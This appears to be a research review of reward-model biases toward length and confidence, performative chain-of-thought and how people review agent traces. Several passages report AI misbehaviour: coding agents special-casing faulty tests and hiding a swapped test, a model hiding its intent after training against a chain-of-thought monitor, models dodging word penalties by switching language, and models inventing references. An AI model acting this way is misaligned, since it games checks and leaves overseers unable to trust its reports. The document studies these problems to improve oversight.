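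Longer answers did not always do better. When the researchers took the longest of the untrained model's eight answers to each open question, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. Answers from length-only training averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for changing the model too much kept it from repeating itself, so it lengthened its answers by being more descriptive. They also warn that the simulated judges may have had a length bias.

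Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often did not reliably solve the problem. The reward model for open questions then did little better than chance, and the scores from the model for conversations were still closely tied to length. Technical questions were the only case where balancing produced shorter answers that the judges also preferred.

### Judges and the request for detail

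An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, can also favor longer answers. AlpacaEval uses such a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model, so the baseline scores 50 percent against itself. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the instructions to the baseline model. Its score rose to 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9 percent when they asked for concise answers with all the necessary information.

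Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three things: which model wrote the answer, how hard the request is for the baseline, and the difference in length. It then calculates what the score would be if the answers were the same length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, although those votes may also be biased by length.

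An overseer who compares agents using a judge whose scores are not corrected for length could therefore choose the agent whose prompt asks for the most detail. The correction helps with such comparisons, but it adjusts scores only after judging and does not stop a biased reward model from lengthening answers during training.

### A bias that has partly reversed

Developers have since tried to build reward models without a preference for long answers, and some have instead produced models that prefer short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a small language model produced an incorrect answer, a correct one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the padded ones 477. Each reward model had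 to score the correct answer above the incorrect one. A model without a length bias would do this equally often for the concise and padded versions.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded correct answer after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
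| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7 percent score reflects a preference for long answers rather than skill at mathematics. The four recent models did 7.5 to 25 points worse with padded answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Some of the drop may be deserved, because any mistakes introduced during padding would justify a lower score.

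The last column shows the effect of a repair. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. The researchers found the average difference between these numbers for padded and concise answers, and removed that component from the numbers for every new answer. This closed much of the gap for most of the recent models and barely changed their accuracy on concise answers.

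A recent reward model that gives lower scores to padded mathematics solutions can still give higher scores to longer chat replies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, generated 64 answers to each of 512 chat requests and scored them with the same five reward models. Within each set, three of the four recent models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with average correlations between length and score of 0.07 to 0.13. The older model's correlation was 0.17.

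### The penalty on expressed uncertainty

Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that admit doubt, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of plain answers. Across four sets of questions, the added words made the models less likely to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The drop averaged 22.6 percentage points and ranged from 9.4 to 30.6 points for individual models.

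On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hesitant correct answer above a plain incorrect one only 26.5 percent of the time. When both answers were incorrect, the hesitant version should have scored higher because it is less misleading, but it did so only 0.7 percent of the time. The researchers removed most of this penalty with the same kind of repair they used for length.

Training an agent on such scores teaches it to leave out its doubts. In the billing example, the agent might suspect that the test it skips at step 31 is out of date. It would probably score higher for stating flatly that the test is obsolete than for admitting that it is unsure, although the reviewer most needs to know that it is unsure.

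### Length inflation and a rescaled reward

A reward model's mild preference for length can still have a large effect after training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3-8B with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They tested the result on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat requests. Standard training raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, the score rose to 92.8 and answers averaged 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was not needed for a higher score on this test.

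The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. Every answer then gains by getting shorter, however bad it is, and a model can raise its reward by writing less without answering any better. Li and colleagues instead multiply the reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer:

rescaled reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄).

Here R is the quality score, first converted to a number between 0 and 1, ℓ is the length of the answer, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the model's answers to the same request. The setting α, which was 0.33, controls how strongly length lowers the score. An answer of average length then keeps 75 percent of its score, and one twice as long keeps 60 percent. Because the formula compares each answer only with others to the same request, answers to a request that needs more length can be longer without losing a larger share of their score.

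The example below compares this with a strong subtraction of 0.6 × ℓ / ℓ̄.

| Answer | Quality score | Length relative to average | Reward after subtraction | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but long | 0.9 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| Poor but short | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

Subtraction ranks the poor answer first, while rescaling keeps the good one ahead. A weaker subtraction would also rank these two correctly, but every strength the researchers tried lowered quality during training.

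Rescaling does not always remove the incentive for brevity. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group and divides the differences by their spread. If all the answers are equally mediocre, they differ only in length, and the division restores the full effect of that difference. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum score, which handles one version of this problem. Exact ties should be rare when a reward model gives fine-grained scores.

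The method was also less effective on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its answers grew from 1,139 to 1,377 tokens on the same test, compared with 2,374 under standard training.

### What can replace the length

Scores and lengths can both look good while a model gets worse in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such side effects by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with a subtracted penalty:

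penalised reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times with each setting. The reward model was again Skywork-Llama-8B.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
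| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. But the model also gave many more wrong answers to open factual questions while stating slightly more confidence in them. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. A developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have found no problem.

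Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where a correction removes one flaw from the reward and training then exploits another. They suggest that the length penalty made the model less likely to express doubt, which the reward model already scores lower. The comparison with λ = 0 is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. Their explanation is less certain because they did not test whether training had come to rely more on confidence.

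The size of the effect is also uncertain. With λ = 8, the 95 percent confidence interval for factual accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent, and the changes at λ = 4 could be mostly due to chance. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens during training. That limit may explain why answers barely grew without a penalty, although the same reward model doubled their length in Li and colleagues' experiment.

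In Fein and colleagues' tests, the five reward models also favoured a user's incorrect suggestion in 24 to 63 percent of the questions that they otherwise got right. An agent trained on such scores could learn to confirm whatever its overseer seems to believe. In the experiment with the length penalty, however, the model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

### Why a test on fixed data cannot reveal the substitution

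Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. They might confirm that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But training leads the model being scored to write new answers, in which traits that were unrelated in the collection may occur together.

In a simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' proof, the original reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length from the sum. The three traits are unrelated in the fixed collection. The corrected reward passes every check there because it does not depend on length and still changes with confidence and quality exactly as before.

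The developer then uses this reward to train one of two models. The first model's long answers tend to ramble, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with quality and 0 with confidence. The second model's long answers are more informative and express more doubt, so length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and −0.5 with confidence. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in both models. Under the proof's assumptions, and in units chosen to simplify the arithmetic, training changes each trait by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded traits, where a rewarded trait's correlation with itself is 1.

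| Model before training | Rise in confidence, original reward | Rise in confidence, corrected reward | Rise in quality, original reward | Rise in quality, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers ramble | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Long answers inform and express doubt | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The correction improves quality for the first model with no side effect, but it lowers quality and raises confidence for the second. No test on the fixed collection can distinguish the two cases, even if the true quality of every answer in it is known, because the collection, the reward model and the correction are the same in both.

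The one exception is a collection of the model's own answers from before training, which a developer can use to estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the model rarely wrote before.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that a published correction passed a fixed test but failed in use. The correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates how reward rises with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts that trend. Across the five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers needs it to compare answers to the same request. In those comparisons, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one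 reward model, the accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

The researchers then surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in rewards, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem. In five, including Fein and colleagues' paper, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these cases the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Twelve others reported better quality in the new model's answers but did not track other traits that could have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of those answers. The missing measurements do not show that the corrections failed. To test whether a correction works, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train or select answers from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence and agreement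 with the user alongside correctness.

### Scores for single reasoning steps

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, come closest to a system that grades an agent's trace. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps from mathematical solutions by repetition or wordier phrasing while keeping their meaning. The longer versions consistently received higher scores.

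The repair combines a penalty for length with a second model that estimates how much of a score comes from length. Random noise in the second model's input obscures the meaning of the text, so the model has to rely on surface features. In one test, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the process reward model chose one. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the repair raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 44.8 to 49.2 percent and made them 44 percent shorter. A simple length penalty made them 11 percent shorter without improving accuracy.

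In this test, a whole solution received the score of its weakest step. If a developer graded an agent's steps this way, the agent would gain most by writing more about the step that looked worst. In the billing example, that would probably be step 31, so the longest explanation in the trace could be for the most doubtful action.

Unlike a step in a written proof, which is only text, an agent's step also changes a file or produces an output. A grader that can see the log can check the agent's explanation against it, which should leave less room for padding.

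### How far the chat results apply to agents

None of these studies measures length bias in research reports or in agents' reports on their own runs. The case for applying the results to agents therefore depends on how closely the writing and grading in the experiments resemble those of agent reports.

Of the text an agent writes, its closing summary is most like a chat reply. Both are messages to a user, and a general-purpose reward model would probably score them in much the same way. A summary may also be harder for a person or model to check than a chat answer, which often stands on its own, because the summary might describe forty steps that the judge has not seen. It is therefore plausible that training affects the length and confidence of summaries.

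Longer justifications written to a template may be more exposed to length bias. A developer can grade them with a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the text mentions risks and alternatives. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer had to include, and answers grew longer during training. Independent judges found the later answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and worse overall. This evidence comes from one training run, but the incentive resembles the bonus for reported factors in the verification game.

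Other training methods create much less pressure of this kind. Developers often reward a coding agent for passing automated tests, and that reward does not depend on how the agent explains its work. Li and colleagues' experiments with automatically checked mathematics answers suggest that length can then rise or fall. Standard training of a seven-billion-parameter model lengthened its answers on one test, from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, and shortened them on a harder one, from 13,213 to 11,079. These figures include the model's reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the length of a final report.

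Even where a reward model grades the report, it is hard to predict whether length will raise or lower the score. The recent reward models gave lower scores to padded answers in mathematics but slightly higher scores to longer answers in chat, and an agent's justification resembles both in some ways. All five reward models penalised expressed doubt on average, which may be a more reliable guide, but those tests used short factual and reasoning questions. Developers of the leading commercial agents also use private reward models, which may behave differently from these public ones.

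*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Much of that growth may be reasoning that helps solve the task, and the estimate does not separate such reasoning from padding.

A more direct test would compare reward models' scores for two justifications of the same agent run, one short and one padded, that contain the same facts. If the padded version consistently scored higher, a developer could train an agent on those scores and see whether its reports grew longer. The developer would also need to check whether the agent still reported skipped tests and doubts, because leaving them out can make a report shorter.

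## Experiments on models whose reasoning is read or graded

A deployer can state in the prompt who will read the model's reasoning. If the model then writes more but performs no better, some of the extra text may be for show. Several researchers have compared models with and without such a notice. Others have looked inside models to see whether the reasoning text contributes to the answer, or have studied the effects of scoring that text during training.

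### One model, watched and unwatched

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* They gave arithmetic and calendar problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. A "watched" prompt told the model that its reasoning would be reviewed and asked for the steps. An "unwatched" prompt asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. They ran each prompt 24 times at medium reasoning effort and 24 times at high.

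With the watched prompt, the model wrote about 1,300 more characters at the medium setting and 1,100 more at the high one. It solved one fewer problem at the medium setting and two more at the high one, which is not a reliable gain. At each setting it made two confident errors (wrong answers without a refusal or a hedging word such as "might"), compared with four under the unwatched prompt.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model changes its presentation when it believes someone is monitoring its reasoning. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the prompt in the monitored condition also asked for steps, while the other prompt asked for brevity. A model that followed these instructions and ignored the reviewer would show the same difference in length.

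The drop in confident errors is doubtful too. A difference of two runs in 24 can easily arise by chance. At the medium setting, the watched model made one more error in total but two fewer confident ones, so at least three more of its errors must have contained hedging or a refusal. The reported hedging rates don't seem to account for these additional errors.

In other tests from the same study, evaluation wording did not always lead to more text. In one, the model had to repair a short piece of faulty code and return only the corrected code in a marked block. The plain prompt produced longer output than the exam-style wording because the model added explanations outside the block. At the high setting, exam-style wording raised the share of correctly formatted answers by 26 percentage points, or five of 19 items. It did not raise the share of repairs that matched the expected patterns, although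 the researchers never ran the code to see whether it worked.

Another prompt required exactly three references with DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications, and allowed no expression of doubt, much like a template that does not accept "none". The model, which had no search tool, produced three strings that looked like DOIs in 35 percent of runs at the medium setting and 25 percent at the high one. When a more lenient prompt let the model say it was unsure, it gave no references about three quarters of the time. Ahmed and colleagues call this avoidance, but a model that cannot look anything up may be right to decline.

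### A comparison that would isolate the reviewer

An experimenter needs four prompts instead of two to separate the effect of mentioning a reviewer from the effect of asking for steps. The lengths below, in characters, are invented. In one column, only the request for steps or brevity affects length. In the other, mentioning a reviewer also adds 400 characters.

| Prompt | Only the request matters | The reviewer matters too |
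|---|---|---|
| Review announced, steps requested | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Review announced, brevity requested | 300 | 700 |
| No review announced, steps requested | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| No review announced, brevity requested | 300 | 300 |

Ahmed and colleagues tested only the combinations in the top and bottom rows, which differ by 1,200 characters in both columns. Testing the combinations in the middle rows would show whether the reviewer matters.

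A full test would also need a prompt that asks for neither steps nor brevity, since many deployers ask for neither. It would include a neutral sentence of the same length as the notice, in case adding any sentence changes the output. The experimenter could also vary the reviewer, for example between a strict security officer and a friendly colleague, to find out whether the model tailors its account to the reviewer. The test would need many more runs. With accuracy near 80 percent, reliably detecting a difference of eight percentage points takes roughly 400 runs per prompt, or somewhat fewer if every prompt uses the same problems.

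### Adding only a notice

Two later studies come closer to this design because they left the rest of the prompt unchanged, although neither measured length.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint stated that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. In some trials, the prompt included a notice telling the model that its reasoning was being monitored and logged, and asking it to make that reasoning accurate. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials without the notice and 21.8 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The change varied by model, with the rate rising from 7 to 15 percent for Claude Opus 4 and falling from 21 to 18 percent for Grok 4.

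The low rates do not show that the models were hiding something. Across the experiment, they chose the hinted answer in only 22 percent of trials, and a model may have no reason to mention a hint it disregarded.

Mehta also ordered the models to look for hints and report any they found. Keyword matching flagged a report in 68 percent of trials that contained no hints. These were not necessarily false reports, because the keywords included "hint" and "notice", so an honest reply that there were no hints would also have counted. A separate test with misleading hints measured the effect on the models' answers, which does not depend on keywords. With the order, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 percent, and the models chose the hinted answer in 53 percent of trials instead of 30. The two groups of trials did not use matched questions, so part of the difference may come from harder questions.

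A notice can have a much larger effect on what an agent does. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks in which one test required a wrong result, so the agent could pass only by cheating. It cheated by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then added one sentence to the prompt and repeated the 60 tasks. He also ran 30 ordinary tasks to check whether honest work suffered.

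| Sentence added to the prompt | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 | 28 |

The most effective sentence mentioned no observer, so the notices may work partly by reminding the agent of a rule, not only by making detection seem likely. In a follow-up, Ghosh told the agent that the session was recorded but that it also had a private tool that nobody recorded or reviewed. The agent cheated on four of 60 tasks and wrote none of the cheats with the private tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the original rate of cheating, but not a smaller shift.

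When Ghosh asked three Claude models for a final report that included anything the user should know, they disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs in one study. An LLM judge caught every cheat from the final report alone. Without the request for a report, Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

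These tasks involved single functions and one company's models, and a question about "anything they should know" invites disclosure. A report written to a template, or for a reader the agent is trying to please, might reveal less. In three runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible test with one that always passes, ran the tests and restored the original. The log recorded this, but the final files showed no trace of it, and a final report could easily miss it.

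### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Some reasoning text doesn't affect the answer, whether or not anyone reads it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out.

Researchers tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. They trained a probe, a small program that uses these numbers to predict which option the model will eventually choose. They applied the probe at successive points in the reasoning and compared its predictions with those of another language model that could read only the text. As a further check, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.

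On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe could predict the final answer well before it was evident from the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe predicted its final answer with more than 90 percent confidence from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose as the reasoning progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of the model reading the text rose at almost the same rate, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was using the written steps to reach its answer. The gap between the probe and the model reading the text was wider for GPT-OSS-120B on these questions, though smaller than on the recall test.

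The visible signs of doubt were often genuine. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked in its written reasoning about half as often when the probe was highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues could not establish that such passages reliably coincide with an internal change of mind.

The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning early, once the probe reached a chosen level of confidence, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97 percent of the original accuracy while removing 68 percent of the tokens on the recall test and 50 percent on the science questions. Their abstract reports reductions of up to 80 and 30 percent, respectively, with similar accuracy, so the reduction depends on the confidence required and how much accuracy a developer will give up.

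Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the written reasoning of nine open models step by step on seven sets of problems. At each step, they estimated the probability that the model internally assigned to the correct answer, treated anything above 30 percent as a commitment to that answer, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The internal commitment and the text matched on 61.9 percent of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58 percent were steps that barely changed the estimated probability, which they interpret as writing that continued after the answer had settled.

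Confidence of 30 percent is weak evidence that a model has settled on an answer. The agreement rate was similar for thresholds from 10 to 50 percent, but even 50 percent confidence leaves considerable doubt. Altering the text provided better evidence. When the researchers replaced the steps that seemed to add nothing, final accuracy did not measurably change. Cutting the reasoning off at one of those steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Both results suggest that many of these steps were unnecessary for the answer.

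The amount of unnecessary text varied greatly between problems. Agreement was 91 percent for one model on logic puzzles with explicit rules, but only 4 percent for another on a planning test. Reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where agreement was low, although this pattern depended heavily on the planning test. A long trace can therefore help a model reach the right answer but mislead a reader about when the model reached it.

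### Surplus text and text written for a reader

Neither study of performative reasoning varied the audience. The studies therefore show that models write text they don't need to reach an answer, but not that they write it for a reader. Such text can arise without a reader, because developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct final answers, as Boppana and colleagues point out, and that reward gives a model little reason to be brief.

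Text that is unnecessary for the answer can still be useful to a reviewer. A justification normally explains a decision the writer has already made, and writing it earlier would not make it better. Performative reasoning misleads when it presents a settled choice as open. In the billing example, the agent's reasoning at step 31 might weigh three ways of handling the failing test after the agent had already decided to skip it. The reviewer would then credit the agent with care that had no effect.

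An experimenter could combine the two kinds of study by using a probe to mark the point at which the model settles on an answer, and varying whether the prompt announces a reviewer. If the announcement mainly lengthened the text after that point without adding useful information, that would be good evidence that the extra text was for display. Longer text before that point might mean that the model was working more carefully. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which deployers of commercial models rarely have.

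### Rewards and penalties for reasoning text

If a grader lowers the score of any run whose reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can score higher either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

Ghosh summarises the best-known experiment on this problem, by Baker and colleagues (2025). A monitor that read a coding model's chain of thought caught 95 percent of two kinds of cheating, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 percent. But after too much training against the monitor, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

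Graders can also reward the wrong thing without such a penalty. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's reasoning text can sway LLM judges even when its actions are unchanged.

Pressure to be brief seems less dangerous than pressure on content, but its effects are mixed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods of shortening chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning in three models and finds that they do not always make the reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. It also cites an experiment in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could supervise the models, but some models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because a counter that looks for spaces finds few words in Chinese text. A second study it cites found that length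 penalties did make monitoring harder, though only in toy tasks.

A developer could instead reward reasoning that helps a monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a design in which an LLM judge reads the reasoning but not the final answer, and predicts whether the model will do a specified thing, such as give a wrong answer on purpose. A separate check of the final answer shows whether the model did it.

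| | Judge predicts the behaviour | Judge predicts no such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour occurs | +4 | −2 |
| Behaviour does not occur | −2 | 0 |

This rewards openness, but it rewards misbehaving openly more than behaving well. Under the reward alone, a model would score highest by giving a wrong answer and announcing it in its reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the design does not guarantee accuracy on the task. The verification game had a similar flaw, because a bonus for audited claims encouraged false ones.

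### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

These effects matter in practice because developers have accidentally exposed reasoning text to graders. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's disclosure that this happened during reinforcement learning (RL). Redwood saw an early draft of the disclosure and discussed it with OpenAI's staff.

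While OpenAI was training several of its models, some of the language models that graded runs could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored 1.5 percent of the runs. OpenAI found that the access had no easily measured effect on the grades. A score for how well a monitor could supervise the models also stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on that score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

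Redwood Research's reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. If the model mentioned dangerous goals in 0.1 percent of the affected runs and the grader marked down only those, it would have penalized 15 runs in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher). The effect on average scores would be too small to see, but the training is so extensive that it might still teach the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer estimates a chance of around 3 percent that the exposure suppressed such statements, and thinks a monitor would probably still detect harmful actions if it did.

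Anthropic had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's runs near the end of training. Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the damage to its conclusions is limited. But Redwood Research warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate bad behaviour look like a mistake.

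The two disclosures show that a deployer cannot assume that reasoning text has never been graded, even if the developer intended to keep graders away from it. Neither shows that the models' reasoning became less honest. Graders may also affect reasoning indirectly. Redwood Research notes in its review that training on a model's outputs can change its reasoning, and that a model trained on text from earlier models may inherit their habits. OpenAI describes its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor today, but warns that this could change, for example if agents become able to reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it.

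### What explanations get right

A model's explanations do contain information about how it behaves, though the evidence so far might suggest they are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the answer, and a faithful one should make the next answer easier to predict.

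For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in one or two respects and predicts what the first model will answer. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers measure the gain as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

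If the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The conclusion also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

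Part of this gain could come from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models. The models seem to have some knowledge of themselves, but plausible explanations from other models provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

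In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. In two of the datasets, though, misleading explanations were generally tied more to relevant factors, such as a person's education, than to race or sex. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble describing complicated judgements, not that they are concealing bias.

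*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures of faithfulness are poorly suited to models' self-explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this inconsistency for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78 percent despite the randomness, but the measured gain was 36 percent. Inconsistent answers therefore explain less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites findings that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate, which an overseer would not see from the explanation.

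It is uncertain how far the positive result extends to agents, because the cases were single yes-or-no judgements in which the models had no obvious reason to misreport. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied a game where two agents shared the results of risky choices. They found that how the agents divided credit and blame revealed little about how far they had taken their partner into account. They tested only one model, but they caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight.

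An explanation can also help with prediction and still omit what a reviewer most needs to know. In the billing example, an accurate account of the new date calculation would help the reviewer predict how the program handles February, so it would score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure even if it left out the skipped test. Ghosh's results suggest that the reviewer would be more likely to learn about step 31 by asking the agent directly whether there is anything else he should know.

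## Experiments with people who review agent records

An informative record helps only if its reader notices what matters. Researchers have tested how often people do by showing participants traces, explanations or requests for approval from agents, making sure that some contained errors, and recording which errors the participants caught.

These experiments measure how long a review takes, how many errors the reviewer misses, and how confident the reviewer is in wrong judgements. These measures are easy to confuse, but a change to a trace can improve one and worsen another. Misplaced confidence matters because a reviewer who has doubts may ask a colleague to look again. Figures for missed errors also need to be accompanied by figures for false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything misses no errors.

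### Three studies of a web agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. The original trace lists the agent's plan, describes each action in text and summarises groups of actions. Screenshots and a live view of the browser appear beside the text, and the final answer comes at the end.

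In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The result was wrong in one of nine finished attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

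These counts show how often the person and the agent failed together, so they combine the agent's mistakes with the reader's. The one failed pizza order shows more clearly how a reader can go wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and according to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because the error was visible only in the cart.

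Participants found the text long and repetitive, and several checked only the final answer unless something in it looked odd. Some noticed a problem but did not act on it. One, for example, saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust the result anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand from finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. Participants judged whether each result was correct, and they could still open the original trace.

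| Display | Right judgements on wrong results | Right judgements on correct results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

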